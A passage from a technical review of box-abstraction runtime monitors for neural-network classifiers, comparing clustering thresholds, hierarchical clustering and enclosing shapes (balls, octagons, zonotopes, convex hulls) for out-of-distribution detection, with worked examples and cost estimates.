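It would help to measure how much empty space a clustering removes. Volume worked well enough for the five vectors, but it fails for many real features. If a ReLU neuron is 0 for every vector in a cluster, the cluster's box has no volume, however wide it is on the other neurons. Wu and colleagues often found such flat boxes, so they count cells in a grid instead.

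For a class with $n$ vectors, they divide the large box's interval on each neuron into $n$ equal parts, which gives $n^d$ cells for $d$ neurons. They leave out any neuron that has the same value for the whole class. A cell counts as covered if any cluster's box touches it. The clustering coverage is the fraction of cells that are covered, so a low value means that clustering has removed a lot of empty space.

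The five vectors give a grid of $5\times5=25$ cells. On the first neuron, the interval from 0.1 to 1.0 has cuts at 0.28, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.82. On the second, the interval from 0.2 to 1.0 has cuts at 0.36, 0.52, 0.68 and 0.84.

- The box $[0.1,0.2]\times[0.5,1.0]$ stays within the first column. It starts in the second row, just below the cut at 0.52, and reaches the top, so it covers 4 cells.
- The box $[0.6,1.0]\times[0.2,0.3]$ starts in the third column and reaches the last one, and it stays within the bottom row, so it covers 3 cells.

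The two boxes share no cell, and the coverage is $7/25=0.28$.

Wu and colleagues print a formula for the number of covered cells, but it gives zero for both boxes, so an implementation should not copy it. The count comes out right if one rounds the upper end up and the lower end down. Let $[a_j,b_j]$ be the large box's interval on neuron $j$ and $[a'_j,b'_j]$ the cluster's. The cluster's box then spans

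$$n_j=\left\lceil\frac{n\,(b'_j-a_j)}{b_j-a_j}\right\rceil-\left\lfloor\frac{n\,(a'_j-a_j)}{b_j-a_j}\right\rfloor$$

parts on that neuron, or one part if its interval there has no length. Multiplying the $n_j$ over all neurons gives the number of cells. For the first box, the two factors are $\lceil 0.56\rceil-\lfloor 0\rfloor=1$ and $\lceil 5\rceil-\lfloor 1.875\rfloor=4$.

The coverage of 0.28 is more than twice the boxes' true share of the area, 0.125, because a cell counts in full even if a box touches only its edge. The error is large here because the cells are large. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, which cut each interval into about 6,000 parts, so the error mostly disappears.

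With this many parts, the ten neurons of the output layer produce about $6\times10^{37}$ cells. Multiplication gives the number of cells in one box, but counting the cells of many overlapping boxes exactly takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower estimate. The upper estimate adds up the cells of all boxes, which counts the cells in an overlap more than once. The lower estimate subtracts from this sum the cells in the overlap of each pair of boxes.

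For example, if two boxes cover 10 and 8 cells and their overlap covers 2, the upper estimate is 18 and the lower one is 16, which is the exact count. The lower estimate is too small when three boxes overlap, because a cell in all three is added three times and subtracted three times, once for each pair, so it isn't counted.

(The lower estimate can also be slightly too high, because two boxes can touch the same cell without overlapping. With thousands of parts per neuron this should be rare.)

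On MNIST the two estimates differed by less than 0.1%, so for practical purposes either will do. Wu and colleagues use their average.

### Searching for the useful range of τ

Coverage is 1 for a single cluster and falls as τ gets smaller and the class splits into more clusters. In the curves that Wu and colleagues plotted for the ten digits, coverage hardly changed near $\tau=0$ or $\tau=1$, so only the thresholds in between are worth trying.

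They find the two ends of this middle range by binary search. For the upper end, the search looks for a low threshold whose coverage is within a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{cov}}$ of the coverage at $\tau=1$. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and tests the midpoint. If the coverage there has dropped by more than the tolerance, the midpoint becomes the new lower bound, and otherwise it becomes the new upper bound. The search keeps halving the interval until it is no longer than a second tolerance, $\varepsilon_{\text{ival}}$.

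Suppose the tolerances are 0.05 for coverage and 0.1 for the length of the interval, and suppose the class gives these (invented) coverages:

| Step | τ tested | Coverage | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.96 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.90 | 0.3125 to 0.375 |

The search returns 0.375 as the upper end, above which the clusters cover almost the entire large box. A symmetric search finds the lower end, below which they cover about as little of it as at $\tau=0$.

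The search relies on coverage falling steadily as $\tau$ falls. This is roughly true for k-means but not guaranteed, because the algorithm starts from scratch for each $k$, so the clusters it finds for $k=4$ need not be subdivisions of those for $k=3$.

The method is attractive because it needs only the training vectors and their existing labels, and no unfamiliar images. For the same reason, it isn't enough to choose the threshold. Coverage measures how much space the boxes leave out, not how many ordinary inputs would fall in that space, so even a monitor with one-vector clusters gets excellent coverage.

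Coverage is also probably less informative for wide layers. If each cluster's box spans 95% of the large box's range on each of 100 neurons, it covers only 0.6% of the large box's volume. Coverage would fall almost to zero with the first split, although the intervals had barely changed. Wu and colleagues plotted coverage for output layers, which have only ten neurons.

### What happened when researchers varied τ

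Henzinger and colleagues used $\tau=0.07$ for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the German traffic signs they used 0.3 and enlarged the boxes by 10%. The traffic signs have fewer than 1,000 training images per class, compared with several thousand in the other three datasets, and they found this too few for the tighter boxes that 0.07 produces. This agrees with the five-vector calculation above, though they report no comparison of thresholds on any of the four datasets.

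Wu and colleagues compared twelve thresholds across 480 monitors for MNIST. The thresholds ran from 1.0 down to 0.1 in steps of 0.1, followed by 0.05 and 0.01. They describe the results at the output layer in most detail.

The number of correctly accepted digits changed only when $\tau$ was very small, in most cases below 0.1. Most of the splitting therefore removed only parts of the boxes that contained hardly any test digits. Wu and colleagues conclude that the boxes were too coarse at most settings. False alarms were rare, but the number of misses was very high, and only small thresholds reduced it substantially.

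MNIST is an easy dataset for this kind of test because its test digits closely resemble its training digits. If new inputs varied more, correct acceptances would probably start falling at a larger $\tau$.

For the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, the threshold didn't affect the monitor's performance. Wu and colleagues also write that shrinking the boxes always yields more correct rejections, but this can be true only of the other six digits. Henzinger and colleagues had used a single threshold for all classes and layers, while Wu and colleagues recommend a separate one for each class at each layer. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches by F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and found that thresholds chosen per class always allowed a higher F1 than a shared one.

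Part of this advantage is automatic, because giving every class the same threshold is one of the per-class options, so the best of those options can't do worse on the images used to choose it. Wu and colleagues don't describe using separate images to pick the thresholds, and if they used the test images, the gain may shrink on new ones. The recommendation is still reasonable, given how much the digits differed, but each class needs enough held-out images to choose a threshold reliably.

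The search for $k$ is the slowest part of building a monitor. Clustering took Henzinger and colleagues 159 seconds on MNIST, compared with 8 seconds for creating the boxes. Wu and colleagues needed about 41 minutes to build all 480 monitors. They advise trying the thresholds in descending order. If the search for $\tau=0.3$ stops at two clusters, every smaller threshold needs at least two, so the search for $\tau=0.2$ can start at two instead of one.

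### Clustering on one list and drawing boxes on another

k-means was a convenient choice, and Wu and colleagues say explicitly that finding the best clustering algorithm for monitors remains an open question. Yahiaoui and colleagues changed three things at once: which features the clustering uses, which algorithm does it, and how the number of clusters is set.

The method can cluster images by short feature vectors and build boxes from long ones, because clustering only determines which images belong together. If images 4, 17 and 52 form a cluster, their box spans the lowest to the highest value of each entry across their long vectors.

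For fully connected networks, the short list is the on/off pattern of the neurons, which Cheng and colleagues also stored in their 2018 monitor. The distance between two images is the Hamming distance, the number of neurons on which their patterns differ. This choice suits ReLU networks because they compute a single linear formula for all inputs that switch on exactly the same neurons. If a box's intervals cross zero on $m$ neurons, the box may contain up to $2^m$ on/off combinations, each with its own formula, so ten such neurons allow up to 1,024. Images with nearly the same pattern disagree on only a few neurons, so a box around them crosses zero on fewer neurons and encloses less unrelated space.

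In convolutional networks, the short list contains each channel's share of active positions. The distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding entries (the Manhattan distance).

Yahiaoui and colleagues tried four different short lists while keeping the boxes the same. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Features used for clustering | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
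|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum per channel | 94.25 | 90.63 | 87.88 | 78.15 |
| Maximum per channel | 94.27 | 90.50 | 87.47 | 77.94 |
| Penultimate layer | 94.07 | 90.64 | 86.68 | 78.82 |
| Share of active positions | 94.47 | 90.67 | 88.03 | 77.45 |

They recommend clustering on the share of active positions, which is best in three columns but by margins smaller than the variation between runs. In the fourth column, which is the hardest test, it is the worst of the four, 1.4 points behind the penultimate layer. The clustering features generally matter much less than the features used for the boxes, where the corresponding gap in the same column was 7.6 points.

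### Why the linkage matters for boxes

Instead of k-means, Yahiaoui and colleagues use hierarchical clustering, which starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the desired number remains. The linkage defines the distance between two clusters. Single linkage uses the distance between their nearest members, complete linkage the distance between their farthest members, and average linkage the mean distance over all pairs with one member from each cluster.

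The vectors (0, 0), (1, 1), (2.1, 2.1) and (3.3, 3.3) show the difference between single and complete linkage. They lie on a diagonal, with slightly longer gaps between neighbours as the values increase. Both methods first merge (0, 0) and (1, 1), the closest pair, but they differ at the next merge.

- Under single linkage, the third vector is only 1.1 steps from the nearest member of the first cluster, and the fourth is 1.2 steps from the third. The third vector therefore joins the first two. The result is a box with an area of $2.1\times2.1=4.41$ and a box that holds only the fourth vector.
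- Under complete linkage, the third vector is 2.1 steps from the farthest member of the first cluster, so it joins the fourth vector instead. The result is two boxes with areas of $1\times1=1$ and $1.2\times1.2=1.44$.

With two clusters in each case, the boxes enclose 4.41 under single linkage and 2.44 under complete linkage. Single linkage tends to follow chains of neighbours, and a long diagonal chain fits an axis-aligned box very poorly because the box must span the chain's full range on every neuron. A long cluster parallel to one axis would fit well, since its box would also be long and thin. But feature vectors need not line up with the axes, so compact clusters are the safer aim.

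Complete linkage also suits boxes because a box's size depends only on the most extreme members of its cluster, and complete linkage merges clusters based on the distance between the two members that are farthest apart. k-means minimises a sum over all members, so a cluster can include one distant vector if the rest are close to the centre, and that vector stretches the box.

Hierarchical clustering also makes it easier to vary the number of clusters, because a single run gives the clusters for every $k$. Going from 20 to 21 clusters undoes one merge, so the two new boxes lie within the old one and the accepted region can only shrink, which k-means doesn't guarantee. However, hierarchical clustering starts from the distances between all pairs of vectors. A class of 500 images has about 125,000 pairs and a class of 5,000 has about 12.5 million, so the work grows much faster than the class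 size. This wasn't a problem on CIFAR-100, where the clustering took 14 seconds, compared with 46 seconds to run the network on the training images.

### How many clusters per class

Yahiaoui and colleagues drop $\tau$ and set the number of clusters to the square root of the number of training images kept for the class, rounded down. A class of 5,000 images, as in CIFAR-10, gets 70 clusters of about 71 images each, and a class of 500, as in CIFAR-100, gets 22 clusters of about 23. They wanted compact clusters without having too many of them, but no theory favors the square root. Unlike $\tau$, the formula doesn't take into account how the vectors are spread, so two classes of the same size get the same number of clusters even if one forms a single tight group and the other forms ten.

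To test these choices, Yahiaoui and colleagues varied the number of clusters for k-means and for hierarchical clustering with each of the three linkages, and measured the AUROC of the exceedance count. Single linkage gave almost the same result whatever the number of clusters. The four-vector example suggests that this happens because each additional cluster tends to split off one outlying vector and leave the large box nearly unchanged. Complete linkage gave the best results on far images, and average linkage usually came between the two. k-means did worse than complete linkage, which they attribute to the weakness of Euclidean distance in high-dimensional spaces. The experiment compares the algorithms but does not test the stopping rule with $\tau$, because they set the number of clusters for k-means directly.

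With complete linkage, more clusters improved the results on CIFAR-10 for both near and far images, but made them slightly worse on CIFAR-100 for near images. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, and the lowest and highest values of a small cluster depend heavily on which few images it contains. The traffic signs, for which Henzinger and colleagues chose a coarser threshold, also had fewer than 1,000 images per class.

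Yahiaoui and colleagues used the square root for every dataset. They had validation images but did not tune on them, because the differences between settings were too small to identify a best one. The square root is a reasonable starting value when there are no held-out images for tuning. Their CIFAR-100 result is a reason to also try fewer clusters for classes of a few hundred images.

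## Choosing the enclosing shape

A box bounds each neuron separately, so it accepts combinations of values that never occurred together in training. Octagons, zonotopes and convex hulls capture some or all of the relations between neurons, but in a layer with many neurons they can raise false alarms on nearly every normal input.

Four feature vectors in a layer of two neurons are enough to compare the shapes: (0, 0), (2, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 2). Both neurons range from 0 to 4, and their values never differ by more than 1.

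### Balls and boxes

A ball has a centre $c$ and a radius $r$, and it contains every vector $v$ with

$$\lVert v-c\rVert\le r .$$

The simplest way to build a ball around a cluster is to use the cluster's mean as the centre and the distance to the farthest vector as the radius. For the four vectors, this gives a centre of (1.75, 1.75), a radius of 3.18 and an area of 31.8. The smallest enclosing ball has a centre of (2, 2), a radius of $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$ and an area of 25.1, but finding it requires solving an optimisation problem.

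A ball has the same radius in every direction, so it fits poorly when neurons have different ranges. If one neuron ranges from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 0.1, a ball wide enough for the first has a radius of at least 5, so it lets the second range over about 10, a hundred times its range in training. Dividing each neuron's values by their range beforehand would remove much of this problem, but it would not help with the four vectors, where both neurons already have the same range.

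The box around the four vectors is $[0,4]\times[0,4]$, with an area of 16. It accepts (4, 0), although the first neuron reached 4 only when the second did too.

### Octagons

An octagon keeps the box's intervals and adds two for every pair of neurons $i$ and $j$, one for their sum and one for their difference:

$$p_{ij}\le v_i+v_j\le q_{ij},\qquad r_{ij}\le v_i-v_j\le s_{ij}.$$

Building an octagon takes one pass through the cluster, recording the lowest and highest value of each neuron and of the sum and difference of each pair of neurons. A layer of $d$ neurons has $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, so the octagon has $d + 2 \cdot d(d-1)/2 = d^2$ intervals. For 40 neurons that is 1,600 intervals, compared with 40 for the box.

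Over the four vectors, the sum ranges from 0 to 8 and the difference from −1 to 1. The sum's range doesn't shrink the box, because every point of the box already has a sum within it. The difference's range cuts a triangle of area $3\times3/2=4.5$ off each of two corners, which leaves an area of 7.

An octagon captures a relation well only when the two neurons change at the same rate. Suppose the second neuron's value is always ten times the first's, and the first ranges from 0 to 1. The training vectors then lie on a line inside a box with an area of 10. The difference $v_2-v_1$ ranges from 0 to 9, and this bound removes only two triangles of area 0.5 each, so the octagon still covers 90% of the box. Dividing the second neuron's values by ten first makes the difference always zero, and the octagon shrinks to the line. An octagon monitor should therefore rescale the neurons before it records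 any bounds.

One can also add bounds for only some of the pairs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, did this for a network from the car maker Audi that reads a camera image and outputs the next point for the car to steer towards. They recorded neuron ranges on images from a stretch of German motorway and used them as the assumption in a safety proof. (According to the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, this work and the box monitor of 2019 arrived at the idea of recording neuron ranges independently.)

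In one study, boxes alone were often too loose for a useful proof, so the researchers sometimes also recorded the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring neurons in the layer. This adds only $d-1$ intervals for a layer of $d$ neurons. Using the ranges from the training data, they could prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead there, and they suspect the network itself is the reason.

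The order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so pairing neighbours captures related neurons only by chance. Pairing neurons that vary together in the training data would make more sense. Tightness also matters more for proofs than for monitoring. An unsafe point in the empty part of a shape can block a proof even if no input ever lands there, whereas a monitor misses unfamiliar inputs only if they land there.

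### Zonotopes and rotated boxes

A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1,\dots,g_m$, its generators. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, define it as the set of all points

$$c+\epsilon_1g_1+\dots+\epsilon_mg_m\qquad\text{with}\quad -1\le\epsilon_i\le1 .$$

A zonotope contains every point that can be reached by starting at its centre and moving along each generator by between −1 and 1 times its length. A generator with several nonzero entries moves several neurons at once, so a zonotope can keep relations among any number of neurons, which may change in any ratio to one another. The range of neuron $j$ is easy to compute because it extends from the centre by $|g_{1j}|+\dots+|g_{mj}|$ in both directions.

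Athavale and colleagues use a small network whose two hidden neurons compute $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ before the ReLU, for inputs between 0 and 1. The neurons' values range over $[0,2]$ and $[-1,1]$, which form a box of area 4. The zonotope with centre (1, 0) and generators (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) has area 2 and contains exactly the pairs of values that can occur. For example, the box includes (2, 1), which cannot occur because the first neuron is 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then the second neuron is 0.

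Zonotopes are popular in verification because a layer's weighted sums turn one zonotope exactly into another. The ReLU introduces error when a neuron's range includes zero, and the method then adds a generator to cover that error. A monitor benefits little from this exactness because it only compares vectors with a shape and never passes the shape through a layer.

Fitting a zonotope to data is harder than fitting the other shapes. A cluster has exactly one smallest box, one smallest octagon and one convex hull, but there is no similarly simple method for finding a zonotope. A zonotope is symmetric around its centre, so if it contains a vector, it must also contain that vector's mirror image. For example, a zonotope centred at (2, 2) that contains (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0) must also contain (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4).

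The hull of these six points is a hexagon, and in two dimensions every symmetric polygon is a zonotope. Half of each side gives a generator: (1, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The area is four times the sum of the absolute determinants of all pairs of generators:

$$4\,(0.25+0.75+0.25)=5 .$$

The centre is a free choice. With the cluster's mean (1.75, 1.75) as the centre, the same construction gives a different hexagon that also has an area of 5. That hexagon extends to (−0.5, −0.5), so it accepts values that neither neuron took in training. One zonotope can therefore contain a new input that another of equal size excludes, and a zonotope need not lie inside the box.

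In two dimensions, the convex hull of a set of vectors and their mirror images through a centre is always a zonotope, but in three or more dimensions it may not be. For example, the hull can be an octahedron, which is not a zonotope because its triangular faces lack the central symmetry that every face of a zonotope has. Fitting a zonotope then requires searching over the centre, the directions of the generators and their number.

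The usual shortcut is a box along the cluster's principal components. These are perpendicular directions $p_1,\dots,p_d$, chosen so that the first follows the greatest spread of the vectors, the second the greatest remaining spread, and so on. The construction has three steps:

1. Compute the principal components of the cluster.
2. For each $p_i$, record the lowest value $\alpha_i$ and the highest value $\beta_i$ of the product $p_i\cdot v$ over the cluster.
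3. Accept a new vector if each of its products lies between $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$.

The result is a zonotope with $d$ perpendicular generators:

$$c=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\alpha_i+\beta_i}{2}\,p_i,\qquad g_i=\frac{\beta_i-\alpha_i}{2}\,p_i .$$

For the four vectors, the principal components are the two diagonals. The rotated box has centre (2, 2), generators (2, 2) and (0.5, −0.5), and area 8. It accepts (4.2, 3.6), which the ordinary box rejects because 4.2 is above 4. A monitor that requires a vector to pass both tests accepts only the overlap of the two boxes, which here is the octagon. Principal components do not always give the smallest rotated box, but they take little computation and capture the strongest linear relations.

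### Convex hulls

The convex hull of a cluster $G=\{w_1,\dots,w_n\}$ is the set of all its weighted averages:

$$H(G)=\Big\{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda_kw_k\ :\ \lambda_k\ge0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda_k=1\Big\}.$$

Building a convex hull can be as simple as storing the class's feature vectors. The difficulty comes at runtime, when the monitor must check whether a new vector is a weighted average of the stored ones. *Random projections for linear programming* (2017) states this membership problem in the same form. *Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability* (2024) cites a general result that each check, for hulls and zonotopes alike, can be done by solving one linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

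The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains the cluster, and it keeps every linear relation. If some weighted sum of neuron values stays below 4 for all training vectors, it stays below 4 in the whole hull. Conversely, for any vector outside the hull, some weighted sum is larger than it is for every training vector. For example, $3v_1-2v_2$ is 0, 4, 4 and −1 for the four training vectors but 5 for the point (3, 2), so that point lies outside the hull.

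For $d$ neurons, a box checks one quantity per neuron, an octagon checks $d^2$ sums and differences, and a convex hull checks every weighted sum of the neurons' values.

The hull of the four vectors is a kite with an area of 4. The table lists the verdicts for five new vectors, using the smallest ball and the zonotope around (2, 2).

| New vector | Ball (25.1) | Box (16) | Octagon (7) | Zonotope (5) | Hull (4) |
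|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4.5, 2) | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| (3, 1) | accept | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| (4, 3) | accept | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| (3, 2) | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| (2, 2) | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |

The octagon rejects (3, 1) because the two values differ by 2. It accepts (4, 3), which lies on its border. The zonotope accepts (3, 2) because that point is the mirror image of (1, 2).

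The point (3, 2) is 0.28 outside the hull, a small distance for a cluster this spread out. If the four vectors came from photographs of cats, the vector from a fifth could easily fall there. The right verdict depends on where the class's other inputs fall, and the table doesn't show that.

### When a tight shape rejects ordinary inputs

A quick test, which uses only the training vectors, is to leave out each vector in turn, redraw the shape around the rest and check whether it accepts the missing one. With the four vectors, the box accepts (2, 1) and (1, 2) but not the two extremes. The octagon and the hull reject all four.

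Random points show the same pattern without the bias of a hand-picked example. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, list a formula by Valtr for the chance that none of $n$ random points in a parallelogram lies in the hull of the others. For four points in a square it gives

$$\left(\binom{6}{3}\Big/4!\right)^2=\left(\frac{20}{24}\right)^2=\frac{25}{36}.$$

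In the other 11 of 36 cases, one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Each of the four points is equally likely to be the inner one, so a triangle around three training vectors has an 11/144 chance, or 7.6%, of accepting a fourth. The box around the same three vectors has a 25% chance of accepting it.

For larger clusters, the number of intervals gives a useful upper bound on the false alarm rate. Suppose a class has $n$ training vectors and a new input comes from the same distribution. On any one neuron, the new value is equally likely to take any rank among all $n+1$ values, so it falls outside the training range with probability at most $2/(n+1)$. The same holds for any fixed weighted sum of neurons. A shape with $K$ such intervals therefore has a false alarm rate of at most $2K/(n+1)$.

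The last hidden layer of the MNIST network that Henzinger and colleagues monitored has 40 neurons. With about 6,000 training images per digit, the ceiling on the false-alarm rate is $80/6{,}001$, or 1.3%, for one box per digit and $3{,}200/6{,}001$, or 53%, for one octagon per digit. The true rates are probably much lower, because an odd input tends to break many related bounds at once. But the ceiling guarantees few false alarms for the box, as long as new inputs resemble the training ones, while it gives almost no guarantee for the octagon.

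The hull has no such limit, and it fails for small clusters. The hull of $n$ vectors has at most $n-1$ dimensions, so it has zero volume in any layer with $n$ or more neurons. The square-root rule of Yahiaoui and colleagues gives clusters of about 23 images for a CIFAR-100 class. In a layer of 512 neurons, the hull of 23 images has at most 22 dimensions, and a new vector would have to satisfy at least 490 exact linear equations to lie in it.

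A box along the principal components is also flat, since 23 vectors have no spread in the remaining 490 directions. An octagon usually has some room around the cluster's mean on all sides, because the mean lies strictly between the lowest and highest value of every pairwise sum and difference, unless one of them is constant.

The flat boxes that ReLU neurons produce do less harm, because a new input of the same class often switches off the same neuron, which then outputs exactly 0 again. A flat direction that combines many neurons lacks this advantage unless the network's structure forces the neurons' values to keep the same linear relation. For example, a layer of 100 neurons that computes plain weighted sums of 40 earlier values always produces vectors in a 40-dimensional space, for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike.

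Finer clustering and tighter shapes both remove empty space from the accepted region, and combining them increases the risk of rejecting valid inputs. In Wu and colleagues' five-vector example of clustering, using two boxes instead of one cuts the accepted area from 0.72 to 0.09. A single convex hull around all five vectors covers 0.31, so clustering removes more empty space here than the tighter shape does. With two clusters and hulls, the first hull is a thin triangle of area 0.025. The second cluster has only two vectors, so its hull is a line segment with no area and will reject practically every new input.

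### Hull membership in many dimensions

In a wide layer, even a large cluster's convex hull fails to enclose many new vectors from the same class. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that in many dimensions, nearly all of a body's volume lies close to its boundary. In a 40-dimensional ball, the part within 90% of the radius holds only $0.9^{40}$, or 1.5%, of the volume. Most new vectors therefore land near the edge, with few training vectors farther out to enclose them.

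Balestriero and colleagues state a theorem on this, which they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988). Let $N$ training vectors and one new vector come from a uniform distribution over a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the chance that the new vector lies in the hull of the others tends to

$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } N>2^{d/2}/d,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } N<2^{d/2}/d.\end{cases}$$

The threshold is about 51 vectors for 20 dimensions, 26,000 for 40 and 11 trillion for 100. These numbers are only a rough guide because the theorem concerns a limit, but the exponential growth matters more than the exact values. With 6,000 images per digit, MNIST is already below the threshold at 40 neurons.

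The upper half of the theorem, as worded, looks far too optimistic. A hull can contain a new vector only if some training vector lies on or beyond the hyperplane that passes through the new vector at a right angle to the line from the ball's centre. In 40 dimensions, half of all new vectors are so close to the surface that the piece of the ball beyond this hyperplane holds less than one part in $10^{29}$ of the ball's volume. No realistic training set would have a vector there, so a hull needs many more vectors than the theorem suggests, which strengthens the case against hulls.

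Feature vectors don't fill a ball evenly, so measurements on real networks matter more. Balestriero and colleagues passed images through a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features at random and counted how many test images fell in the hull of all training images. From their counts, the table gives the share that fell outside, which would be a monitor's false-alarm rate. The last two rows give the ceilings $2K/(n+1)$ described earlier for an octagon and a box around 50,000 vectors, the size of the training sets for MNIST and CIFAR.

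| Shape | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, MNIST (measured) | 5% | 48% | 86% |
| Hull, CIFAR (measured) | 8% | 79% | 100% |
| Hull, ImageNet (measured) | 10% | 74% | 99% |
| Octagon (at most) | 0.4% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Box (at most) | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.12% |

The MNIST figures vary with the choice of features, by 17 points for 20 features and 12 points for 30. The other figures are steadier. With all 512 features, the share of vectors outside the hull can't be lower, because a vector inside the hull stays inside when some features are dropped. These hulls also enclose every class at once, whereas a monitor's hull would enclose one class or one cluster, with far fewer vectors.

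Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, also found that the test images fell outside the hull of the training set in a 64-dimensional feature space learned by a ResNet. Networks classify most such images correctly, so falling outside the hull is a very weak sign of trouble.

The difficulty depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, rather than the number of neurons itself. In simulations, Balestriero and colleagues varied the number of dimensions while keeping the data in a flat four-dimensional subspace, and the extra dimensions made no difference. They did matter when the data lay along a single curve that bends through all the dimensions. A hull may therefore work at an output layer with ten neurons, or on a handful of principal components, though the first column of the table suggests a false-alarm rate of 5% or more even then.

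Two-dimensional plots are a poor guide to whether a convex hull would work. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods, including t-SNE, to plot the corners of cubes with eight or more dimensions. No corner of a cube lies in the convex hull of the others, but in the plots many appeared to lie among them.

*Random projections for linear programming* contains a result that could help. A random projection reduces a long vector to a few weighted sums with random weights. Vectors in the hull always land in the projected hull. A vector outside the hull stays outside with high probability if there are enough sums, and fewer are needed the farther out it lies, relative to its distance from the farthest hull vector. With few sums, vectors just outside the hull could end up inside while distant ones stay out, which is what a monitor needs. This is a conjecture that still needs testing on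 a monitor.

Another way to soften the hull is to measure the distance to it. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) propose this distance as a test for unfamiliar inputs in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*. In pixel space, the distance to the hull of the MNIST training images separated most MNIST test images from CIFAR-10 images. They also report that the hulls of the two datasets overlap even less in feature space. Digits and colour photographs are very easy to separate, so these results are weak evidence that the test would detect new classes that resemble the known ones.

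### Tests on actual monitors

Only one published experiment seems to compare enclosing shapes in a monitor. Henzinger and colleagues built three monitors for MNIST, using balls, octagons and boxes at the second-to-last layer, and a fourth using boxes in four layers. They judged balls too coarse to be effective, because neurons have different ranges. The boxes in four layers caught more unknown digits than the octagons and raised fewer false alarms. They also took 2 seconds, compared with 121 for the octagons.

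The comparison favours the boxes, since they had four layers and the octagons had one. Nobody ran octagons in four layers. An octagon always lies inside the box around the same vectors, so on a single layer with the same clusters, an octagon monitor catches everything that the box monitor catches and raises at least as many false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues show the sizes of these differences only as bars in a chart. Their experiment does establish that, starting from boxes in one layer, adding layers helped more than adding pairs of neurons. They also remark that their trials with more precise shapes than boxes were "not convincing".

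Wu and colleagues considered zonotopes and polyhedra, the family of flat-sided shapes that includes convex hulls. They chose boxes based on a preliminary study and on the storage and computation needed to keep a shape, build it, check membership and adjust its size. They don't report the study, so readers can't tell whether the other shapes detected worse or only needed too much storage or computation. They believe their search for a useful range of $\tau$ would also work with these other shapes, whose volume is hard to compute in many dimensions.

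Later work has mostly not revisited the choice of shape. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues lists several extensions of the box monitor, but none replaces the box with a zonotope or convex hull. *LoRA-BAM* also kept boxes, as did Yahiaoui and colleagues.

The closest related work is *Random Polytope Descriptors* (2020). It encloses each class in a random convex polytope, a flat-sided shape meant to take less computation than the exact hull, and treats everything outside all the polytopes as out-of-distribution. The features come from autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an input and rebuild it, rather than from the monitored classifier. Unlike a box monitor, it therefore doesn't check whether a classifier's prediction fits the classifier's own feature vector.

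The evidence on shapes is limited to one experiment on an easy dataset, and there are apparently no published error rates for zonotopes or hulls in this kind of monitor. The geometry is clearer and supports using the box as the default in any layer with more than a few dozen neurons. When boxes miss too much, the best-supported remedy is to monitor another layer as well.

A partial octagon is probably the most promising untested alternative. For a layer of 40 neurons, one could rescale the values, pick the 40 pairs that vary together most closely, and bound only the difference within each pair, along with each neuron's own range. That makes 80 intervals instead of the full octagon's 1,600. With a single shape enclosing 6,000 vectors, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be roughly 2.7%, compared with 1.3% for the plain box and 53% for the full octagon.

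## What a membership check costs

The monitor runs on every input, so its check should take little time compared with the network's computation. Boxes easily meet this requirement. Octagons and rotated boxes use a lot of memory in wide layers, and general zonotopes and convex hulls require solving an optimisation problem for each input.

### Boxes, octagons and rotated boxes

The monitor checks a box with two comparisons per neuron, one against the lower bound and one against the upper, and can stop at the first violation. If the predicted class has several boxes, the monitor tries them in turn and stops at the first one that contains the feature vector.

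Accepting an input therefore takes a full pass through one box, plus partial passes through the boxes tried before it. Rejecting an input takes a partial pass through every box of the class. Partial passes are often short. If a random tenth of the values are out of range, the monitor finds the first after checking about ten neurons, however wide the layer is.

An octagon's $d^2$ intervals have $2d^2$ bounds. For a layer of 84 neurons, the monitor computes 6,972 sums and differences and makes up to 14,112 comparisons, while a box needs at most 168. It makes sense to test the single-neuron intervals first, because a vector that fails one of them is outside the octagon and the monitor can skip the pairs.

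Checking a rotated box takes one matrix multiplication, which computes the feature vector's products with all $d$ directions, and two comparisons per product. With 84 neurons, this is 7,056 multiplications, about as many additions, and 168 comparisons. Each cluster normally has its own directions and therefore needs its own matrix multiplication. Using the same directions for all clusters of a class would require only one, but the boxes would be looser.

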